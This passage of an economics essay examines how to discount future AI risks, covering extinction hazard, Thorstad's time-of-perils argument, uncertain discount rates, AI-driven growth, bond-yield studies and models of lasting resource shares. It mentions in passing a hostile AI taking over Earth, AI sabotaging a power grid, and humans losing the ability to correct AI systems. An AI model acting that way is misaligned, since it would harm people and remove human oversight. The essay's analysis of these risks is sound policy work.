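For someone with a ρ of 1 percent who revises h from 0.1 to 1 percent, the one-off policy loses almost half its value and the lasting one triples in value. The paradox is weaker the more impatient people are. Growiec and Prettner mention that economists usually set the discount rate in their models of the whole economy at around 5 percent. If ρ were that high, the same revision would lower the value of the one-off policy by 15 percent and multiply the value of the lasting one by seven. The paradox is strongest when ρ is zero, because the lasting policy is then worth u/h per unit of proportional reduction in h, so its value also falls as h rises.

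Both calculations hold the size of the cut fixed, in percentage points or as a proportion, while h changes. But people usually revise h upwards because they have learned of a particular danger that a policy can target. Suppose the whole rise from 0.1 to 1 percent comes from AI, and a safety programme can permanently remove a tenth of the AI part. The programme was worth nothing before the rise. Afterwards it lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.91 percent, which is worth almost ten years of welfare at a ρ of zero and more than two years at a ρ of 1 percent.

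A government that puts h in its official discount rate can also make the simpler mistake of counting the hazard twice. Suppose ρ is zero, h is 1 percent, and a policy would permanently halve the hazard. The policy would raise humanity's expected future from 100 years to 200, so it is worth 100 years of welfare. If an analyst correctly forecasts how much the policy raises the chance of survival in each future year, but then discounts those gains at the official 1 percent, the result is only 17 years, because the analyst has discounted the gains for the same risk that the policy reduces. The right method is to calculate the value of the future under each hazard and subtract one from the other.

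Some choices don't depend on h at all. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons*, Ord keeps the chance of survival separate from pure time preference and considers a technology that would multiply everyone's welfare by k forever if humanity survives its development, which happens with probability s. The gamble breaks even when s equals 1/k, whatever the values of ρ and h, because both discount the two sides of the comparison equally. Doubling welfare would therefore justify at most a 50 percent chance of extinction. But this result holds only if later risk is the same whether or not we take the gamble, and many safety policies aim to lower later risk.

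### Thorstad's argument

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) makes a more general case against the idea that high risk makes prevention more valuable. He argues that believing existential risk this century is very high, say 20 percent, undermines the belief that reducing it has astronomical value, far beyond that of relieving poverty or disease. People often hold both beliefs.

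The argument starts from a model that Ord had used to show what the second belief requires. Ord describes the value of prevention in this model as large but not overwhelming (*Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, 2014). The model divides time into centuries, each worth v and each with the same risk of extinction H, and has no time preference. (Stern's h of 0.1 percent a year is an H of 9.5 percent, and an H of 20 percent is an h of 0.22 percent.) If we count only the centuries that humanity survives, the future is worth v(1 − H)/H, which is four centuries' worth of value if H is 20 percent and 999 if H is 0.1 percent.

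If we lower this century's risk by a fraction f and can't affect any later century, the gain is fv, where v is the value of one century, whatever the level of risk. Halving a risk of 20 percent per century adds ten percentage points to our chance of surviving this one, and surviving is worth five centuries, counting this one. Halving a risk of 2 percent per century adds only one point, but surviving is then worth 50 centuries. The gain is half a century's value in both cases, and removing this century's risk completely would gain only one century's value.

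Other versions of the policy make high risk look worse:

- If we cut this century's risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is inversely proportional to H. One point is worth a twentieth of a century when H is 20 percent and half a century when H is 2 percent.
- If we cut the risk in every century by a tenth, the gain is only five-ninths of a century when H is 20 percent. Cutting it by nine-tenths in every century would gain 45.
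- If later centuries are worth more, because there are more people or they live better, prevention gains value, but low-risk worlds benefit most. When the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5v at an H of 20 percent and 495v at an H of 2 percent.

Longtermism is the view that our most important choices matter mainly through their effects on the far future. Thorstad suggests that people who reject it could rely on extinction risk instead of defending pure time preference. The argument works only if the risk stays high. At a constant risk of 20 percent per century, more than 99 percent of the value of the future lies in the first 25 centuries.

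On whether safety policy passes an ordinary test, Thorstad's argument is much less damaging than it first sounds. Cutting this century's 20 percent risk by 1 percent, to 19.8 percent, is worth a year of the world's welfare. Thorstad accepts that prevention could still be valuable at the margin, and sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on prevention. The argument is stronger against tiny reductions. A cut of one trillionth would add about ten months of life in total across eight billion people, and lifting a few people out of poverty may well do more good.

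The exact cancellation also requires ρ, the rate of time preference, to be zero. In that case, eliminating one year's hazard is worth one year of welfare at any h. With ρ at 1 percent, it is worth about a month when h is 0.1 percent and six months when h is 1 percent. A high risk may also cost less to reduce. The forum post *Existential risk* recounts Ord's claim, made in an interview, that prevention is worthwhile whether risk is low or high, because the future is worth more when risk is low, and when risk is high the problem is probably neglected, so early efforts achieve a lot. But neglect depends on spending, and a large risk can attract plenty of money without becoming easy to reduce.

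### What if the danger is temporary?

The discussion so far has assumed a constant hazard, which is hard to believe of AI. Rendall distinguishes ongoing risks, such as asteroid strikes, from risks attached to a single transition. If people survive the arrival of AI systems far more capable than themselves, much of the danger may be over.

The discount factor depends heavily on whether the extinction risk persists or ends. A 10 percent chance of extinction over the next 20 years is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.53 percent a year. If the hazard continues at that level, welfare in 500 years keeps 7 percent of its weight. If the hazard falls to zero after 20 years, welfare in 500 or 5,000 years keeps 90 percent.

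The "time of perils" hypothesis says that we live in such a period, with high existential risk now and very low risk later if we get through it. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations acquiring the power to destroy themselves before they learned to control it. Thorstad agrees that this could rescue the astronomical value of prevention, on two conditions. The dangerous period has to be short and the later risk has to be very low. If the period lasts N centuries at a risk of H each, and the safe future afterwards is worth S, most of the gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is

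f × H(1 − H)^(N−1) × S.

The middle part shrinks quickly as N grows, because saving ourselves from this century's danger achieves little if many more dangerous centuries follow. Thorstad compares it with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for one weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person is all but certain to die, and might as well enjoy the time left. These are Thorstad's results for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, when H is 20 percent during the dangerous period, in centuries' worth of value:

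| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Without a safe period at the end, the same cut would be worth 0.1.

Thorstad doubts that we can expect today's high risk of extinction to give way to lasting safety, and examines three reasons for expecting it. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Greater unity between nations would help, but the largest already hold more than 15 percent of the world's people, so acting for everyone would raise the stakes for them less than sevenfold, and risk has to fall by much more than that. The second is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend a growing share of their resources on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology causes most of the risk,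 that safety technologies can themselves be dangerous (a device for deflecting asteroids could also aim them at Earth), and that governments rarely spend money as well as the argument requires. The third is that people will settle other planets. That would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in 10,000 per century, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile AI system that had taken over the Earth.

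These are good objections, but they leave out the most important route to safety, which is that AI itself could end the dangerous period. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman expects existential risk to fall to very low levels within a few centuries, partly for general reasons such as wealth that protects people from natural disasters and cheap ways to detect pathogens. Shulman also expects trustworthy AI systems to outnumber and contain dangerous ones, and to enforce treaties between states indefinitely. Shulman thinks this sort of lasting safety is more likely than not.

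The reply also works with lower odds. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that risk drops to 0.01 percent per century after two dangerous centuries, and a 95 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent forever. The 10 percent cut is then worth about 8 centuries, 80 times its value if risk is sure to stay high, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely safe future. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that future would more than double the cut's value. Ord argues similarly in *The Precipice* (2020) that if we are unsure how dangerous the future is, the safest plausible future has the most influence on the answer because it lasts the longest. Rendall applies this to the dispute over Stern's figure. If Stern's hazard and one a tenth as large are equally likely, humanity can expect to last 5,500 years, the same as if h were 0.018 percent, which is much closer to the lower figure than to the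 average of the two.

Much then depends on whether 5 percent is reasonable. Rendall suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival and, when a reader asked why, called this a subjective judgement. In the discussion under Thorstad's post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter argues that the claim that risk is high now is the surprising part of the hypothesis. Anyone who accepts that claim shouldn't be very surprised if risk falls again, since a patient who survives an infection usually returns to normal. Another replies that risk could just as well swing up and down, or climb with each new technology, and that the hypothesis needs one of many possible patterns, a short danger followed by very great safety. Thorstad asks for a mechanism that would make risk fall quickly and keep it down. That is a fair demand of anyone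 who claims lasting safety is likely, but it gives weaker grounds for being at least 99.9 percent confident that lasting safety won't happen.

An arrangement that could hold extinction risk near zero for a million years would be very hard to reverse, so it would be a form of entrenchment. If the arrangement were bad, the safe future would be worth much less than in these calculations, and its value could even be negative.

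Time preference also matters here, but Thorstad's model leaves it out. The model also moves in steps of a century, which are too long to represent AI timelines, as Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* points out. The next table uses years and gives the value of a one-off cut of one percentage point in the chance of extinction today, in terms of the world's yearly welfare. The hazard stays at 0.5 percent a year forever in one case and falls to 0.001 percent a year after 50 years in the other.

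| Pure time preference (ρ) | Hazard stays at 0.5% | Hazard falls after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 779 years |
| 0.5% | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 1.5% | 6.0 months | 6.7 months |
| 3% | 3.4 months | 3.5 months |

With no time preference, the prospect of lasting safety multiplies the value of the cut by almost 400. At a ρ of 0.5 percent it adds 60 percent, and at 3 percent it adds almost nothing, because time preference already gives almost no weight to the centuries in which people would benefit from that safety. The dispute between Thorstad and Shulman therefore matters mostly to people who set ρ at or very near zero. Someone who uses Nordhaus's later figure of 1.5 percent can ignore it, and would still value each percentage point cut from the risk at about half a year of the world's total welfare.

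## How do uncertainty and faster growth change the rate?

The calculations so far have assumed a known, constant discount rate. This is unrealistic for the next few centuries, because nobody knows what capital will earn in 2150 and AI might make economies grow several times faster than they do now. Uncertainty about the rate gives distant losses more weight, while faster growth reduces the weight only of losses of goods.

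### Averaging discount factors

When the discount rate is uncertain, we should average the present values that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves. *Determining Benefits and Costs for Future Generations* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2013) shows why with an example in which the discount rate on consumption is equally likely to be 1 percent or 7 percent permanently. The present value of $1,000 in a century is $367.88 at 1 percent and 91 cents at 7 percent, which average to $184.40. Discounting at the average rate of 4 percent gives $18.32, about a tenth as much.

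The general result comes from Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. If the rate r₁ has probability p₁, the rate r₂ has probability p₂, and so on, then a dollar in year t has an expected present value of

A(t) = p₁e^(-r₁t) + p₂e^(-r₂t) + …

The effective rate is the single constant rate that would give the same answer, which is −ln A(t) / t. It falls over time because the high-rate scenarios make up a shrinking share of the sum. After 100 years, the 7 percent scenario supplies only a quarter of 1 percent of the total, so almost all the remaining value comes from the 1 percent scenario. Weitzman proved that the effective rate always ends up at the lowest rate that has any chance of being right.

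| Years from now | Effective rate since today | Rate from that year to the next | Weight compared with a certain 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.05 times |
| 50 | 2.3% | 1.3% | 2.4 times |
| 100 | 1.7% | 1.01% | 10 times |
| 200 | 1.35% | 1.00% | 200 times |

Weitzman wanted to explain why discounting makes many people uneasy. Few people feel that a cataclysm 400 years away matters much less than one 300 years away, yet a constant 4 percent discount rate makes the later one count 55 times less. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, the later one counts 2.7 times less.

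Uncertainty about the rate therefore raises the present value of remote harms much more than that of early ones. If a permanent loss of one unit of goods a year begins in year 200, its present value is 0.008 years' worth of the loss at a rate known to be 4 percent and 6.8 years' worth with the uncertain rate, about 800 times as much. If the loss begins in year 10, the figures are 17 and 49. The value still roughly triples because the loss continues into the centuries where the low rate dominates.

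The result depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If the rate were drawn afresh each year, with equal chances of 1 and 7 percent, high and low draws would offset each other and the effective rate would be 3.96 percent at every horizon. Weitzman thought persistence was realistic because the return on capital a century from now depends on inventions that we can imagine no better than people in 1900 could imagine computers. The argument also doesn't undo any discounting that we are sure about. If we knew that the rate would be 4 percent for the next 30 years, every later loss would first shrink to 30 percent of its size, and the rate would begin to fall only after those 30 years.

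Weitzman includes pure time preference among the unknowns about the far future. That makes sense if ρ is a forecast of how impatient people will be. If ρ is a moral judgement, averaging over different values of it needs a further argument, because someone convinced ρ should be zero has no reason to average that with other people's 3 percent.

### Gollier's objection

The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that we can also compare a project's costs and benefits at the end instead of the beginning. A dollar invested for a century grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and $1,096.63 at 7 percent, an average of $549.68. A project that will pay $1,000 in a century then beats the investment only if it costs less than $1.82 today. Under Weitzman's method, it could cost up to $184.40.

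In Gollier's calculation, the effective rate rises from 4.4 percent over 10 years to 6.3 percent over 100, and approaches the highest possible rate over longer periods instead of the lowest. Both methods start from the same probabilities, and each looks reasonable alone. Economists called this conflict the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved this disagreement together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2010). They explain that the methods agree once people plan their consumption optimally and we adjust the probabilities for risk. The disagreement came from adding up dollars from different scenarios as if each dollar did the same amount of good.

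People who plan well save until the last dollar does as much good spent today as it would do later with interest. Suppose a dollar spent today does the same good whether the rate is 1 or 7 percent. Invested for a century, it grows to $2.72 at 1 percent and $1,097 at 7 percent, so each later dollar must do about 400 times as much good in the 1 percent scenario. If we weight the scenarios by how much good a later dollar does in each, the 1 percent scenario gets 99.75 percent of the weight. The expected value of the invested dollar then falls from $549.68 to $5.42, and the most we should pay today for $1,000 in a century is $184.40, which is Weitzman's answer.

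The exact match at $184.40 depends on today's dollar being equally useful in both scenarios. If people who learn the true rate would change what they consume now, the effective rate follows a different path. But Gollier and Weitzman conclude that the long-run rate still declines towards its lowest possible value. In *Declining Discount Rates* (2014), Cropper, Freeman and colleagues note that Britain and France have adopted declining rates and ask whether the United States should follow.

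### Growth driven by AI

The growth term in the Ramsey rule, ηg, has no natural ceiling. With ρ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and growth in consumption per person of 10 percent a year, the discount rate on consumption is

1 + 1.5 × 10 = 16 percent,

leaving out the hazard. Goods ten years away then keep a fifth of their value. People would be 2.7 times as rich by that time, and at an η of 1.5 an extra dollar would do 22 percent as much good as it does now. Time preference takes off the rest.

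Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary enormously. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, model one path on which AI resembles earlier information technology and output per person grows by 2.1 percent a year. On another, AI resembles the Industrial Revolution and growth reaches 4.1 percent by 2100. At the far end, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, take 30 percent growth in world output as their benchmark for AI that transforms the economy and stays under control. If consumption per person grew at these rates, the same ρ and η would give:

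| Growth in consumption per person | Discount rate on consumption | Weight of goods after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 4.15% | 66% | 29% |
| 4.1% | 7.15% | 49% | 12% |
| 10% | 16% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 46% | 1% | 0.0001% |

At a 16 percent discount rate, losing a fixed quantity of goods every year forever, starting in year 10, counts only as much as losing 1.3 years' worth of those goods now. An official who expected an economic boom and applied this rate to everything would conclude that almost nothing after the 2040s matters.

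The table exaggerates the effect over long periods, because growth of 10 percent a year for a century would make people 22,000 times as rich. Gluzberg and Katz (2018), in *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth*, assume instead that consumption levels off at some maximum the planet can support. The growth term then shrinks towards zero, so the discount rate on consumption falls towards ρ even without uncertainty. Suppose growth starts at 10 percent but consumption levels off at 20 times today's level. By their formula, the average rate over the first century is 5.5 percent instead of 16, and a loss of goods at the end of that century counts about 36,000 times as much as it would if growth had stayed at 10 percent.

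An uncertain boom also reduces the present value of distant losses less than one might expect. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 2 percent or 10 percent forever, so that the discount rate is either 4 or 16 percent. The average of the two rates is 10 percent, but the effective rate is 8.3 percent over 10 years and 4.7 percent over 100. However rich the boom might make people, a 50 percent chance of it can remove at most half the weight a future loss would have without it.

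This protection is weaker for harms that AI itself causes. Weitzman's averaging assumes that the size of a payoff does not depend on which scenario comes true. If AI systems could sabotage an electricity grid only in a world where AI had also produced 10 percent growth, a fixed amount of damage in year 10 should keep 20 percent of its weight, not the 44 percent given by averaging the two scenarios. Many AI harms will be like this, because the capabilities that make people rich also make the systems dangerous.

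Ordinary ups and downs in growth lower the discount rate only slightly. People save a little more when their future income is uncertain, which reduces the rate by half of η squared times the variance of growth. If η is 1.5 and yearly growth typically strays 2 percentage points from its average, the reduction is less than a twentieth of a percentage point. Doubts about the long-run growth rate matter far more because mistakes about it accumulate year after year.

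### Why the growth discount cancels for lives

None of this justifies discounting the loss of a life at 16 percent. That rate is for goods, and before applying it to a year of life we must value that year at the price that will apply when it is lost, as Greaves advises.

Measure welfare so that zero means a year no better than not being alive. Someone with consumption c_t gets u(c_t) from a year of life, and giving up one unit of goods costs them u'(c_t), where u' is the welfare from one extra unit. The year is therefore worth

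u(c_t) / u'(c_t)

in goods. This is the value of a statistical life, applied to a single year.

Next we bring those goods back to the present. Gluzberg and Katz derive the discount factor by asking when a small investment leaves total welfare unchanged. The answer is e^(-ρt)u'(c_t)/u'(c_0), where c_0 is consumption today. Multiplying the two gives

[u(c_t) / u'(c_t)] × [e^(-ρt) u'(c_t) / u'(c_0)] = e^(-ρt) u(c_t) / u'(c_0).

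The term u'(c_t) cancels because growth makes each unit of goods less valuable but raises, in the same proportion, the number of units that a life-year is worth. This leaves time preference and the welfare of the person living in year t, and growth increases that welfare. With a background hazard, the time-preference factor becomes e^(-(ρ+h)t), so the rate is again the discount rate on welfare.

Take a person who consumes $50,000 a year and values a year of life at $250,000. Ten years of growth at 10 percent raises their consumption to $136,000. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1.5, a life-year in year 10 is then worth $1.3 million. These are the present values that three analysts might report if all of them discounted at 16 percent:

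| Price of a life-year in year 10 | Present value |
|---|---|
| Stays at today's $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Rises in step with consumption, to $680,000 | $137,000 |
| Follows u(c_t)/u'(c_t), to $1.3 million | $262,000 |

The last figure is slightly above $250,000 because a higher standard of living makes the year better to live, which adds about 16 percent, while time preference takes off about 10 percent. The middle row shows a mistake that is easier to overlook. A price that rises in step with consumption removes the growth discount when η is 1, but at higher values of η the price has to rise faster. An analyst who lets the value of a life rise with income can therefore still discount lives heavily without intending to.

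The cancellation applies to any harm whose effect on welfare doesn't shrink as people get richer. In *Policymaking for Posterity*, Summers and Zeckhauser (2008) make the related argument that the greater wealth of future generations may strengthen the case for preserving environmental amenities, because people with plenty of goods will care relatively more about what goods can't replace.

AI policy analysts therefore need to discount each harm at the rate that fits what people would lose. The next table keeps growth at 10 percent, ρ at 1 percent, η at 1.5 and the background hazard at zero.

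| Harm | What people lose | Discount rate | Weight after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud or sabotage costing a fixed amount | Goods | 16% | 20% |
| Damage that takes a fixed share of output | Goods, in growing amounts | 6% | 55% |
| Deaths, including extinction | Years of life | 1% | 90% |
| Loss of control that leaves people comfortable | Security and a say in their future | 1%, if the welfare loss is constant | 90% |

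Climate damage from data centres is mostly a loss of goods, though it can also kill people. Ye and colleagues estimate that, without stronger climate policy, warming caused by AI on the Industrial Revolution path would cost the equivalent of 23 percent of consumption every year, even after AI has helped people adapt. Because the damage rises with output, discounting it at the rate for a fixed sum would understate its present value.

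Loss of control is the hardest to classify. If people lose income or property because they can no longer correct AI systems, that is a loss of goods. But they also lose the ability to protect themselves and change course, and it's doubtful that this matters less to rich people, who might well pay a larger share of their income to get it back. Someone who thinks comfort makes up for powerlessness could reasonably discount the loss of this ability at a higher rate, but they would have to defend that view of what makes life go well, since a growth forecast can't show whether it's right.

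### What interest rates show about expected growth and extinction

If faster growth and a higher hazard both raise the discount rate, investors who expect either should already want higher interest rates. Chow and colleagues base a method of forecasting AI on this idea. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow now and save less, and people who expect humanity to die out also have little reason to save. Either expectation reduces lending and raises real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, the real rate would rise to 31 percent if people were certain of 30 percent growth.

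This has not happened. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post. They observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year maturities were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly wrong about it.

Growth and interest rates are loosely linked in past data. Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth in dozens of countries. Each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with real rates that were 0.2 to 1 point higher, with an average of 0.53. At that average, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent would add about 4 points to real rates, far less than the 12 points that an η of 1.5 implies. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in interest rates.

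Chow and colleagues have only indirect evidence about extinction, from individuals who learn that they may die early. For example, people who find out young that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the claim that people invest less when they expect a shorter future, but it doesn't show that bond prices reflect the risk of human extinction.

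A boom might not raise interest rates. If people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, a boom that enriches all of them equally won't make an extra dollar less valuable. New products could have the same effect by giving rich people more things worth buying. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. In these cases, expected extinction would still raise interest rates, but expected growth would not. The 16 percent in the Ramsey example would then be too high, because it assumes that extra goods become less valuable as consumption grows.

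### Bond yields around AI releases

The most direct test is to measure how bond yields change when new AI models come out. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) first studied 15 releases from five labs. Their July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025. They tracked yields on ordinary and inflation-linked US government bonds for up to 30 trading days before and after each release, then compared the changes with those before and after random dates from the same years, using 5,000 sets of dates.

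Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. After allowing for the many bonds tested, random dates would produce such a result about 4 percent of the time in the window of 15 days either side of the release. The figure is 13 percent in the longer window, so the pooled evidence is only suggestive.

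It becomes stronger when Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases by what they revealed. Forecasters on the website Metaculus brought forward their median date for general artificial intelligence around the time of 17 releases, and pushed it back around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the first group. Chance would produce such a fall less than 1 percent of the time in the short window and 4 percent of the time in the long one. Yields did not rise around the other 13 releases, possibly because even those raised the forecast chance of human-level AI by 2040, by half a percentage point on average.

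Good news about AI seems to lower interest rates, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. If one typical investor with an η of 2 set bond prices, each release would have cut either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. The second number is the first multiplied by η. We can't tell from yields which of the two fell, because the hazard and the growth term both affect the same rate.

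Both readings are hard to believe. Across 30 releases, the cuts in the chance of an extreme event add up to 2.9 percentage points. Investors in 2022 would therefore have had to put that chance at 2.9 percent a year or more, then lower it as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi also found that ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-linked bonds with the same maturity. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability alone should not have changed their relative price.

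Interest rates could also fall without investors expecting slower growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi describe the mechanism, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, and the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds may end up poorer. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that one-year interest rates could instead rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent otherwise, if households raced to build up wealth because it would determine their share of AI labour. Whether AI raises or lowers interest rates depends on who gains from it and how they prepare for it.

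Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) suggest an explanation in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around good releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern. In a further complication, Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases that kept the model's weights private and rose around those that published them.

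Newer work makes it even harder to infer beliefs about AI from the level of interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, study the natural rate, the real short-term rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates for the United States have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, and a Reuters columnist attributes higher estimates to the AI boom and the expected surge in productivity. But Christensen and Rudebusch found that changes in the natural rate over three-day windows around AI news added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. AI could still have raised rates gradually, as firms borrowed to build data centres, without the effect appearing in those windows. The paper's data, like those of Andrews and Farboodi, stop at the end of 2025.

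### What yields can tell a government

A government can learn from a bond yield what it costs to borrow, and so part of what it gives up by paying for a safety programme. A sudden change in yields may also show that investors take some large effect of AI seriously, as Andrews and Farboodi conclude. But we can't infer ρ from yields, and we can learn little from them about harms in year 200, since none of the interest rates in these studies covers more than 50 years. Yields also reflect how markets value goods, so even if we could read the discount rate on consumption perfectly from them, we would still need to remove the growth term before applying it to lives.

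This matters because governments look to market interest rates when setting discount rates. The US Council of Economic Advisers (2017) cited falling real interest rates when it recommended lowering the smaller of the government's two standard rates from 3 percent to at most 2 percent. A government that follows yields in this way would respond badly to AI risk, because it would give future losses less weight just as the danger became apparent. If investors came to fear a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction and real yields rose from 2 to 3 percent, the weight on a loss 50 years away would fall from 37 to 22 percent. Evaluating a policy to reduce that danger would then involve the double counting described earlier.

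If yields rose because of a boom instead, the government would discount future deaths more heavily even though they would be no less bad. In Maresca's 2026 model, growth would be 11 percent and the safe rate close to zero. A government that copied that safe rate would wrongly give future goods almost their full weight, even though people would on average be far richer. With the ρ and η used above, the Ramsey rule would give a discount rate of 17.5 percent.

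## When does a permanent shift in control of resources matter today?

Bond yields cover a few decades at most, but a shift in control of resources could outlast any bond. Some economists and AI researchers think that human-level AI will change who controls the world's resources, and that the new division could then last. That would be a steady state, meaning that each group's share of resources no longer changes over the long run. If people end up with less than they could have had, they lose something every year from then on. Preventing a loss that starts in T years is worth e^(-rT)/r times the yearly loss. Here r is the discount rate on welfare, ρ + h, because the loss is in welfare.

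Some models fix the total stock of resources as well as the shares. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) divides a single unit of resources between people and AI systems. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) holds society's productive resources constant while the number of AI agents rises. A fixed stock is a fair assumption for land or star systems but a poor one for a booming economy. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income today. They expect that share to approach 100 percent only if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

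The formula also works when people lose a fixed share of a growing economy, provided η is 1. If η is higher, the yearly welfare loss shrinks as the economy grows.

### Why no one's share has lasted so far

The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on who controls what today. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) explains why, and why AI might change this. It considers which values resources serve rather than who owns them, because an owner's heirs may want different things. These values include ordinary self-interest as well as ideals.

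In Christiano's simplest model, whoever controls resources this year also controls what those resources produce next year. If everyone reinvests everything, total resources grow but each group's share stays the same, so people with a particular set of values who control 1 percent of the world's resources keep that share indefinitely.

However, some owners spend part of their returns, and their share falls. Under the saving formula from Ramsey's special case, the wealth of an owner who earns a return of i grows at a yearly rate of (i − ρ)/η, where ρ only describes how owners behave. If two owners have the same return and the same η, the ratio of their wealth changes at a yearly rate equal to the difference between their values of ρ, divided by η. The return cancels out because it adds equally to both growth rates.

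If an owner with a ρ of zero holds 1 percent of the world's wealth, everyone else has a ρ of 3 percent, and η is 1.5, the patient owner's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. That owner holds half of the world's wealth after 230 years and 99 percent after 460. In Christiano's model, the shares stop changing only when extremely patient values control almost everything.

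Nothing like this has happened. Christiano says this is because people are the world's most important resource and nobody can control the next generation. The table lists four ways this has broken up fortunes and how machine intelligence could remove each one.

| Why shares have not lasted | What machine intelligence could change |
|---|---|
| Children only partly adopt their parents' values | Owners could choose the values of new AI systems directly |
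| Most income is wages, so 1 percent of capital earns about 0.3 percent of world output | AI systems do the work, so 1 percent of capital earns about 1 percent of output |
| Governments tax large fortunes and redistribute them | AI systems that win equal political representation could defend the share of the values they hold |
| Owners die, and their managers and successors want different things | An AI manager could share its owner's values exactly and run indefinitely |

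Accidental losses don't make an owner's share of the world's resources shrink over time. If those resources grow by 2 percent a year and accidents destroy 1 percent, everyone's holdings grow by 1 percent and their shares stay the same. Bystanders might gain what an owner loses, but in an economy of machines the bystanders are also property, so someone who owns 1 percent of everything will collect about 1 percent of those gains.

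Christiano calls this outcome plausible but very far from certain. The claim about politics looks like the weakest of the four, because it depends on governments giving AI systems a say in taxation. Economists have given the most attention to the claim about wages.

Capital has earned between 20 and 40 percent of national income in developed countries. Trammell and Patel explain that its share hasn't kept growing because extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise. If robots and AI can do all the work, extra machines stay useful however many there are, and capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality could settle at a Gini coefficient of about 0.95, on a scale where 0 is complete equality and 1 means that one person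 receives all the income. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising beyond 0.95, because the rich save more and have access to better investments.

The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that this needs extreme assumptions. Either people must have no comparative advantage in any task, or the return on capital must always exceed depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting. If the return falls to that level first, accumulation stops while workers still earn part of the world's income.

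### Final shares, timing and the transition

A policy can change who ends up with what, when the steady state arrives, or only what happens on the way there. These effects respond very differently to the discount rate. Write L for the yearly gain in welfare. A policy that changes the final shares from year T onwards is worth

L × e^(-rT) / r.

A policy that delays a bad steady state by D years, without changing it, is worth

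L × (e^(-rT) − e^(-r(T+D))) / r.

And a policy that helps for the first n years of the transition, and then leaves no trace, is worth

L × (1 − e^(-rn)) / r.

Here are the results for a gain of 5 percent of yearly welfare, with T, D and n all equal to ten years. The entries are in years of the world's present welfare.

| Discount rate on welfare | Better final shares | Ten-year delay | Ten better years of transition |
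|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 49.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

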